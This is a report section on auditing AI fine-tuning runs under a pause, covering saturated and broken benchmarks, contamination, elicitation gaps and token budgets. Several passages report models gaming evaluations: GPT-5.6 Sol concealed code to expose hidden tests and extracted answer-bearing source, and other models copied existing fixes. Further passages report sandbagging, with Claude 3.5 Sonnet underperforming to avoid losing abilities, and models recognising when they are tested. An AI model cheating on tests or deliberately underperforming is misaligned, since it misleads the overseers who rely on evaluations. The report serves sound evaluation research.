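| 50% | 74.1% | 24.1 points |
| 80% | 92.0% | 12.0 points |
| 96% | 98.6% | 2.6 points |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points |

A model with a 98.6% chance on each of 100 independent questions answers them all correctly about 24% of the time. The run would therefore pass roughly three times in four, even though the same improvement would raise its score on a harder test by 24 points.

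Faulty questions make the problem worse. If the answer key is wrong for four of the 100 questions, no improvement can raise the score of a parent already at 96%. The evaluator can check this quickly, because the parent failed only four questions.

A practical rule would be to count a test towards a pass only if the parent model scores between about 20% and 80% on it. If a domain has no such test, its verdict should be "undecided". The evaluator can keep easier tests to detect losses.

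FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how quickly AI models can saturate a hard test. The hardest problems can take a specialist days. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original version. After Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for Astra. Later that month, AI models had collectively solved every problem and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

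Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of which are public and don't count towards the score. Astra's score of 98% therefore means it solved 40 of the other 41. If Astra were the parent, a tuned model could gain at most one problem, or 2.4 points, so every run would pass under a three-point margin. An effective pause would slow this kind of saturation because the best models would stop improving, but the evaluator needs tests that still have room for gains on the day the pause begins.

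Other domains have the same problem. OpenAI also reports a score of 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, the room left for improvement depends on the harness. Astra scored 99.9% in one harness and 62.7% in the standard one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### Newer mathematics tests

The newest mathematics tests use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Astra solved two of them, or 3%.

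Such a test leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, but it measures small gains poorly. With the slope used above, five more index points would raise a score of 3% to about 8%. That is only three or four extra problems, few enough for luck to matter, and a smaller gain could easily leave the score unchanged. The test is useful for detecting a large jump in mathematical ability, but the evaluator also needs problems of intermediate difficulty, which the parent model solves perhaps one time in three.

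Epoch AI has another set of unsolved problems, each with its own program for checking answers. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that models get four runs at each problem, and that a mathematician confirms any solution the program accepts. Four runs give more information than one about a model that rarely succeeds, but far less than the hundreds of attempts that researchers use to tell whether training created an ability or surfaced an existing one.

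### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. The method, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, starts with people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to the model and fits a curve, which can be written as

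chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%.

Fitting the curve requires tasks shorter and longer than the horizon, and METR has few long ones. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

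Suppose fine-tuning doubles a model's horizon from 16 to 32 hours, and β is 0.7. Its chance of completing a one-hour task rises only from 87% to 92%. Its chance of completing a 16-hour task rises from 50% to 62%, but across five such tasks that adds only 0.6 of a success on average. Random variation in the results could therefore hide a doubling of the horizon, which would normally be alarming.

The length of long tasks is also uncertain. When METR (2026) released the current suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The same release enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised many existing ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Random variation and new software account for part of these changes, but METR attributes much of them to the changed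 tasks. At roughly five index points per doubling, GPT-5's rise equals about three points, more than the two-point margin in the example agreement. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

An auditor must test both models on identical tasks and analyse the results with identical code. Comparing the two models' success rates task by task is simpler than comparing their time horizons, and it avoids the expense of timing people on 16-hour tasks.

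METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a longer test called MirrorCode, built with Epoch AI, in which a model must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can complete some of these tasks, which would take people weeks. METR also used eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack its own infrastructure. It found agents much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at work where progress is easy to check. Tests of those weaker skills probably have the most room to show a gain, and an auditor of hacking ability should want them anyway.

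### Broken tasks in SWE-bench

A test can have a low ceiling without anyone noticing. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from twelve public projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and companies widely used it to report progress.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited, mostly hidden tests that reject correct solutions. One hidden test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name the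 problem description doesn't mention. Other tests check for fixes to problems that the description leaves out.

That comes to about 82 faulty problems. If a model can't solve any of them honestly, the highest score it can honestly reach is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%. A parent model at that level could honestly gain less than three points, however much a developer fine-tuned it.

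OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later retracted the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken.

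If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 of them must have been on broken tasks. Some of these tasks have hidden tests that are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution.

Impossible tasks shrink the measured gain. If 30% of tasks are impossible, a ten-point improvement on the sound ones registers as seven points. Lenient tests can inflate the gain by giving a model points for work that doesn't function. Evaluators should remove broken tasks before the audit begins, because a developer whose model has just failed the audit will look for every fault that inflated its gain and have no reason to mention those that shrank it.

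### Contamination

A model that has trained on a test's questions or answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Fine-tuning can introduce this contamination between the two measurements. For example, a run's training data may include recent public code that contains solutions to a programming test, even if nobody intended to cheat.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified tested directly for contamination. GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying to elicit details they should not have had. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of the wording for some tasks, and Gemini could do so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that appeared in the software's release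 notes but not in the problem description.

A model can also look up the answer during the test. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor summarising research by the coding company Cursor, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from finding the existing fix in the project's history or online. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after models copied solutions from project histories. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever leads to a passing score, so a run could teach a model to search for answers more often. The auditor would then see a higher score even though the model had not become better at programming.

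#### Paired versions

To detect contamination, evaluators can write a new version of each published task that requires the same steps but changes the names, numbers or target software. The parent and tuned models then attempt both versions. Suppose the parent solves 60% of the published tasks and 58% of the new ones, while the tuned model solves 75% and 60%. The gain is fifteen points on the published tasks but only two on the new ones, so most of the fifteen points probably come from familiarity with the published tasks. A gain of twelve points on the new tasks would mean the model had learned a skill that carries over, even if its training data closely resembled the test. The pass rule should use the gain on the new versions.

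Epoch AI has made a similar comparison with FrontierMath. OpenAI funded the test and has access to some of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI keeps others to itself. On the original Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. With scores from only one model, it is hard to tell whether the hidden problems are easier or harder than the rest. An audit also has the parent model's scores on both groups, which makes any unusual gain on the visible problems much easier to interpret.

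#### Fresh and private tasks

Unsolved problems are free of contamination until someone publishes a solution that models can memorise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by the end of October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI suggests removing any problem whose solution was published before a model's training cutoff, and comparing all models on the rest.

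An audit should use the date the fine-tuning data ends as its cutoff. If the parent model's training data stops in June, it cannot include the October proofs, but the data for a November fine-tuning run could. The evaluator should then remove the 17 problems for both models, which leaves 51. The declaration should also list any unpublished solutions the developer already has, because training on them would compromise the test just as much.

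Private tasks are the other main remedy, and OpenAI recommends them. For its own GDPval test, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. But a task is private only if the developer being audited can't see it. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check answers to its unsolved problems, and says OpenAI is the only buyer so far. These programs check whether an answer is right, which is the signal reinforcement learning needs, so a buyer could in principle train a model against the test.

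Private tasks also get used up. If the evaluator has 1,000 and each audit exposes 100 on the developer's machines, the supply lasts for ten audits. A company that does 300 runs a year would exhaust it in less than two weeks. Secure testing environments allow each task to be used for longer. Without them, the evaluator should save private tasks for risky runs and borderline results, and use rewritten public tasks for the rest.

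### How to count cheating

Even with sound and unfamiliar tasks, the result can depend on how the evaluator scores a model that breaks the rules. This happened when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. On one task it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

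METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. By the conversion used above, that is a gap of about 23 index points, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was only 6.6 points ahead of V3. The conversion is unreliable at this range, and METR considers none of the three results robust. Still, the choice of scoring rule changes the result by more than any plausible gain from a single permitted run.

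When fine-tuning changes how often a model cheats, the audit's verdict can depend on how cheating is scored. Suppose a parent model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 5 and fails 45, while the fine-tuned model solves 46 honestly, cheats on 25 and fails 29. If cheating counts as failure, the score falls by four points. If it counts as success, the score rises by sixteen. If the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts, the success rate rises from 53% to 61%. With a five-point margin, the run passes only under the first rule.

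None of the three rules fully measures ability. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can hide a gain. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving it out removes data unevenly. Excluding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

The best remedy is to close the loophole and let both models try the task again. METR warns that the prompt and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so these must stay the same. For cases that nobody can repair, the agreement should name one scoring rule and require the evaluator to publish the result under all three rules. If the rules produce different verdicts, the result is undecided. Some cheating is direct evidence of a frontier capability. A model that breaks into a protected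 file to find the answer has shown some skill at hacking, and the evaluator should record that in the hacking domain even if the programming task earns no points.

### What cheap tests miss and what better ones cost

Automated tests need tasks with a clear goal and a result that a program can check, and most real work has neither. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained and suit a newcomer with little background, whereas an experienced employee relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. A fine-tuning run might therefore improve a model's ability to pass automatic checks without making its work more useful, or improve its planning and judgment in ways the checks don't detect.

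In biology, a model can correctly identify the mistake in a written procedure and still be little help to a novice with a failed experiment. Only a laboratory trial with human participants can measure that help. The trial needs separate groups for the parent and tuned models because participants learn during the trial.

Surveys of a developer's own staff can be an unreliable measure of how much a model helps them. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence about its models' effect on AI research, and concluded that the results provided little information about the level of risk. The sample was small, and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

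Details that Epoch AI and METR publish allow rough estimates of what the different kinds of test cost. The laboratory trial is an invented example.

| Test | Cost for one model |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4: 41 problems, one attempt each | Up to 41 million tokens, or $820 at an assumed $20 per million |
| METR's software tasks: about 1,000 runs | At least one to two weeks |
| FrontierMath Erdős: 68 problems, one attempt each | Up to $20,400, and up to 72 hours per problem |
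| Laboratory trial: 20 novices for two weeks | 40 person-weeks, plus laboratory and supervision |

METR says its runs should take about a day in theory. They take longer because the model has to be set up, tasks and software need repairs, and several people check suspected cheating. Testing both models in parallel would save calendar time but not staff time. If the tuned model passes and becomes the parent for another run, the evaluator can reuse its scores as long as the tests and conditions stay the same.

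Making and checking the tasks can cost more than running them. Epoch AI's main expense for its unsolved problems is paying mathematicians. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers looked at each of 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. At an hour each, those reviews would take one engineer about 36 working weeks. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant for work that included a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do. Auditors can skip the human comparison, but they still have to check for faulty tasks.

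At these prices, automated tests in all five domains are affordable for every declared run. Long tasks suit runs that involve reinforcement learning on hacking, AI research or autonomous work, and any run whose quick results are close to the margin. A laboratory trial is realistic only a few times a year, perhaps when the automated biology score has risen noticeably or many small runs have accumulated since the last trial.

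## Drawing out the full ability of both models

Even a good test records only what the evaluator manages to get out of a model. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and what the model could do if fully elicited. An audit has one such gap for each model, and both affect the result:

measured gain = true gain + parent's gap − tuned model's gap

Suppose the parent would solve 60 of 100 tasks and the tuned model 66, both at full ability. The true gain is six points, so with a margin of three points, the run should fail.

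| Parent's gap | Tuned model's gap | Scores | Measured gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 → 56 | 6 | Fail |
| 20 | 10 | 40 → 56 | 16 | Fail |
| 10 | 15 | 50 → 51 | 1 | Pass |

In the second row, poor elicitation of the parent produces a false gain of ten points, enough to fail a run that had added nothing. In the third, poor elicitation of the tuned model hides five points of gain, so the run passes. Mediocre elicitation can still give the right answer if the gap is the same for both models, because equal gaps cancel out. But nobody can observe a gap directly, and equal effort doesn't guarantee equal gaps.

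A developer benefits when the parent model scores high and the tuned model scores low, so it will supply its best prompts and tools for the parent but has no reason to do the same for the tuned model. The evaluator can therefore accept all the help offered with the parent, then try each of those methods on the tuned model.

### How far elicitation can move a score

METR (2024) compared the effects of fine-tuning and elicitation on 195 tasks, ranging from repairing servers to answering science questions. In a simple harness, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks as a raw pretrained model and 30% after OpenAI's post-training. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

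Part of the rise from 5% to 30% may not come from post-training. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and thought more work would probably have raised its score. If another week had raised it to 15%, the measured gain from post-training would have been 15 points instead of 25.

Elicitation can matter far more than this. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. In a new harness called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An evaluator who tested the parent in the old harness and the tuned model in the new one could have measured a gain of 66 percentage points even if the training had no effect.

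A specialised harness doesn't always draw out more ability than a general-purpose one. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Neither Claude Code nor Codex produced a significantly longer time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Increasing Opus's token limit in Claude Code from eight million to 32 million per task barely changed its result.

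These findings are compatible. The 2024 experiment also included two popular open-source harnesses, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. A model can lose most of its score with a poor harness, while replacing one competent harness with another may change the score little. The auditor's first job is therefore to make sure nothing is broken for either model.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

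Astra is an unusually clear example. On the day of its release, it had two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, one from each of two harnesses. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and shorten long conversations by summarising them (compaction).

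| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All ten scores come from the same model, Astra. If an auditor used the Standard harness and tested the parent at high effort but the tuned model at maximum effort, the tuned model would appear to gain 7.9 points even if both were identical copies of Astra.

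Journalists made a similar mistake with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage, including TNW's own launch article, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. About 37 points of the apparent 92-point improvement came from the change of harness.

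The remaining 55 points may not measure only skill at the games either. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and switched on compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so Sol had to work out each game again and again. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

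A model that takes good notes loses less performance when a harness deletes its reasoning, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes exceptionally precise and dense. A fine-tuning run that only taught better note-taking could therefore raise the Standard score considerably while hardly changing the result in the other harness.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness compares all models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a pause is meant to limit, because customers will have those features. But Astra has already reached the measurement ceiling with the Provider Adapter, so an auditor would need harder games in that harness and could use the Standard score as supporting evidence.

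### Equal effort with separate prompts

Both models should start with the same harness, tools, token budget and number of attempts. A shared setup is usually fairer to a parent and its tuned version than to models from different companies. METR's preliminary results suggest, for example, that Opus 4.5 does better in a simple loop of actions, while GPT-5 does better in a harness that proposes several actions and compares them.

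But fine-tuning can change how a model responds to instructions, how long it reasons and when it stops, so one prompt may not suit both versions. Suppose the evaluator writes one prompt for each model and tries both prompts on both models:

| | Parent | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the parent | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| Prompt written for the tuned model | 44% | 57% | 13 |
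| Each model's better prompt | 50% | 57% | 7 |

Identical treatment gives either a loss of two points or a gain of thirteen, depending on whose prompt the evaluator uses. Comparing each model at its best gives seven, which is the fairest figure of the three. The evaluator could organise the work as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into a development set, for trying out prompts and tools, and a test set that nobody uses until the end.
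2. Label the models A and B, so that the people doing the elicitation don't know which is the parent.
3. Spend the same number of working days and trial runs on each model, using only the development set.
4. Try the best settings for each model on the other one, and choose each model's final settings from all the results.
5. Run both models on the test set without further changes, except to repair faults under rules agreed beforehand.

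The fourth step addresses a problem METR ran into in 2024. METR had developed most of its improvements on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it acknowledged might have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

The repairs in the fifth step can follow guidelines from METR (2024), which sort failures by whether an evaluator could fix them. A spurious failure, such as a refusal, a formatting mistake or a bug that cuts off the instructions, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. METR saw one in Codex, where GPT-5 often ended its work by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Some failures lie in between because fixing them would cause trouble elsewhere. For example, checking every step prevents mistakes but can use up the token budget on a long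 task.

Under these guidelines, evaluators correct spurious failures even during the final test, either by repairing the fault and running the task again or by counting the attempt as a success. They try to fix real failures only on the development set. A third party can read the transcripts of failed attempts and check whether the evaluators handled each one correctly. METR describes the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them when it published them.

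The guidelines were written for testing one model, where the main worry is a score that is too low. In an audit, giving the parent too much help can be just as harmful. If an evaluator repairs eight of the parent's failures on a 100-task test and three of the tuned model's, and every repaired attempt succeeds, the measured gain shrinks by five points. The person who decides on repairs therefore shouldn't know which model is which either. Blinding will sometimes fail because a model's style can reveal which one it is, but it takes very little effort.

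### Scores at several token budgets

Even when both models get the same token budget, the evaluator must decide how large it should be. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mostly with far larger budgets than usual. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, six models made ten attempts at each task, half of them with feedback on whether an answer was correct. The table shows how many points the models gained on average when the budget rose above its usual level.

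| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

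The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems, and the size of the gain varied widely between models. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. If fine-tuning has the same effect, an evaluation with a small budget will miss some of the gain from fine-tuning. A parent and a tuned model might score 40% and 42% with a million tokens, a gain of two points, but 48% and 58% with ten million, a gain of ten.

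The effect on hacking tasks is even larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* bases its time horizon on an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for frontier models from roughly two hours to fourteen. AISI also found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most to a pause.

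An auditor should plot both models' scores against tokens used and apply the margin at every budget tested. The evaluator can run each task just once with a large budget, note when the model first succeeds, and work out what the score would have been at any smaller budget. METR did this in 2024, but it had not told the models how many tokens they had. A model told its limit may use its tokens differently, so the evaluator would need a separate run to measure its score at a small budget.

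If the tuned model's curve is still rising at the largest budget, its score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth as

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is the number of points the model would gain from ten times the budget if it kept improving at the same rate. A rise from 56% to 58% over the second half of the budget gives a growth of 6.6 points. Growth counts as weak when it is below one point. This is a demanding standard: in a test with 500 attempts, at most one could succeed for the first time in the second half of the budget. Many tests won't meet it at an affordable cost, and the auditor should then report how fast the score was still rising.

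Some limits affect one model much more than the other. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), OpenThinker3-7B, a small reasoning model, gave valid answers only 3.8% of the time with a limit of 4,098 tokens per answer, but 55.9% of the time with a limit of 32,768. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 13.7% to 91.3%. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to reason at greater length, so a limit that suits the parent may cut the tuned model off before it finishes reasoning. The audit would then miss the gain, even though it treated both models identically.

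More tokens don't always help a model that is failing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that typically used its whole budget when it failed a hacking task, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. Another model ended its attempts long before it reached the limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) repeated 21 runs that had stopped at five million tokens, this time without that limit, and some agents improved substantially while others didn't. An auditor has to read the transcripts to find out whether a model failed because it ran out of tokens or because it had no other approach to try.

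The number of attempts and the feedback between them need the same care. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment by 6.4 to 17.3 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the improvement was 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Newer models also benefited less from dividing a budget among ten short attempts, and a few did better with one long attempt. The auditor should try both arrangements on both models, since either arrangement could favour one model.

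### A short fine-tune by the auditor

Prompts and larger budgets may still leave an ability untouched. The auditor can go further by training a copy of each model on the same small set of development tasks and then repeating the test. In this invented example, the margin is again three points:

| | Parent | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools only | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| After the auditor's fine-tune | 54% | 65% | 11 |

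The first test missed much of the ability that could easily be drawn out of the tuned model, so the run should fail. If instead the first gain were ten points and the second only one, the developer's run would mostly have taught the model something the parent could learn in an afternoon. Whether such a run passes depends on the purpose of the pause, because ordinary customers can't retrain the parent to get those ten points. A strict agreement would require both gains to stay within the margin.

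The best evidence for this step comes from models with deliberately hidden abilities. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. On multiple-choice questions, good prompting was enough. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, didn't work. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the models built to be most resistant. The team recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

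The auditor's training will also teach the models something, so it isn't a pure measurement of what they could already do. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 examples were enough for a large gain in mathematics. It is safer to train on a few dozen examples that show the task format and how to use the tools, and both models must see the same ones. The same training settings can improve one model and damage the other, so the auditor should try several settings on each and keep each model's best result.

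These copies may be more capable than either model in the audit. They belong in the lineage record and in quarantine, and the evaluator should delete them once the result is final.

### Sandbagging and recognition of tests

The gaps described so far are accidental, but sandbagging creates one on purpose, and a model may do it without the developer's involvement. Apollo Research reported an early case in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse at arithmetic when it could read documents linking a high score to the removal of its abilities. The situation was constructed, so the result doesn't show how often models underperform in ordinary tests.

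A model that can recognise a test is more likely to behave differently in one. Needham and colleagues studied this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models transcripts of tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for the human comparison group. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it, but recognising it removes one obstacle to doing so. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

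The AI Futures Project suggested that fine-tuning on research tasks and an automated review of the company's work would probably expose sandbagging, but it didn't test this. AISI tested something close to the fine-tuning part in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify which ones.

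The second team couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Testing based only on the models' outputs failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Fine-tuning worked much better, and a single correct demonstration of a task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

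This distinction matters less for an audit than for an accusation of deception, because the pass rule depends on the size of the gain. If the auditor's fine-tune brings out the tuned model's full ability, the run can fail without anyone proving intent. Proof of intent is necessary only if the agreement punishes deliberate deception more severely than an accidental breach.

Fine-tuning has a limit that better technique won't remove. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators need examples of the ability they want to bring out, which they have for known types of software flaw but not for types no human has discovered. A tuned model could hide such an ability even when evaluators fine-tune it on every known flaw. During a pause, this limit is less worrying for a small run than for a new, much larger model, but it becomes more serious as the best models become more capable than the people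 who write the tests.

Reviewing training records may catch a developer that arranged for a model to underperform, provided the records are complete. It won't help if the behaviour was an unintended result of ordinary training, or if the relevant work took place in an undeclared run. In evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR combined its test results with the model's visible reasoning and OpenAI's statements about how it had elicited the model's capabilities and what pressures the model had faced in training. Such statements are more useful if the developer would be penalised for false ones.

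An unexpected drop in performance on a few tasks is weak evidence of sandbagging. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even though their overall scores rose. A consistent drop across a domain, especially one the developer never mentioned in its declaration, is a better reason to investigate.

### Bounding the gap that remains

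As Barnett and Thiergart point out, no principled method shows when elicitation is complete. An auditor can still estimate how much the remaining gaps are likely to affect the gain. Rearranging the equation gives

true gain = measured gain + tuned model's gap − parent's gap

The parent's full ability can't be lower than its measured score, so the true gain is at most the measured gain plus the gap between the tuned model's full ability and its measured score. To estimate that gap, the auditor can ask a second team to improve the tuned model's score, as METR's guidelines recommend, and pay the team for every point it adds. If the first team measured a gain of one point and the second raises the tuned model's score by four, the gain could be as high as five. The auditor can then try the second team's methods on the parent and subtract any increase in its score from the five.

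A full allowance for poor elicitation would make most audits impossible. METR's extra elicitation work on GPT-4 added eight points to its score. If an auditor added eight points to every measured gain, a run with a three-point margin could pass only if the score fell by at least five. The allowance should instead reflect the difference between the two models' gaps between measured score and full ability. That difference will usually be smaller because the same people apply the same methods to closely related models.

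The auditor can estimate that difference by giving the elicitation team the same checkpoint twice under different labels. The true gain is zero, so any measured gain comes from uneven elicitation or luck. If ten such trials produce differences of up to two points, the auditor could subtract two points from the margin and pass only runs with a measured gain of one point or less. But unlike identical copies, a parent and its tuned version may respond differently to the same prompts, so the auditor should also practise on older pairs of models that several teams have already studied, and on a password-locked model like those in *The Elicitation Game*, to see whether the team finds the hidden ability.

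Any bound will weaken with time. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that better post-training methods or harnesses could make a model much more dangerous after its evaluation, and suggests forecasting and monitoring such improvements. For an audit, this means keeping sealed copies of both models and testing them again when a clearly better method appears. The agreement should state whether a new result can overturn an earlier pass. If it can't, a developer that knows of a better harness will have a reason to keep it secret until the audit is over.

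The bound also depends on whom the pause is meant to guard against. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators only need to be better at elicitation than the likely attackers. This is realistic if the attackers are amateurs, but much harder if the attacker is a state that has stolen the weights. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had brought out. Auditors should therefore include with their verdict a record of their elicitation effort, including the working days, tokens per task, amount of fine-tuning and methods tried, so that others can judge who might be able to do better.

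## Telling a gain from measurement noise

An evaluator who tests the same model twice will rarely get the same score. Even with perfect elicitation, a measured gain of two points could be a real improvement from the fine-tuning run or the result of chance. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

### Sources of noise

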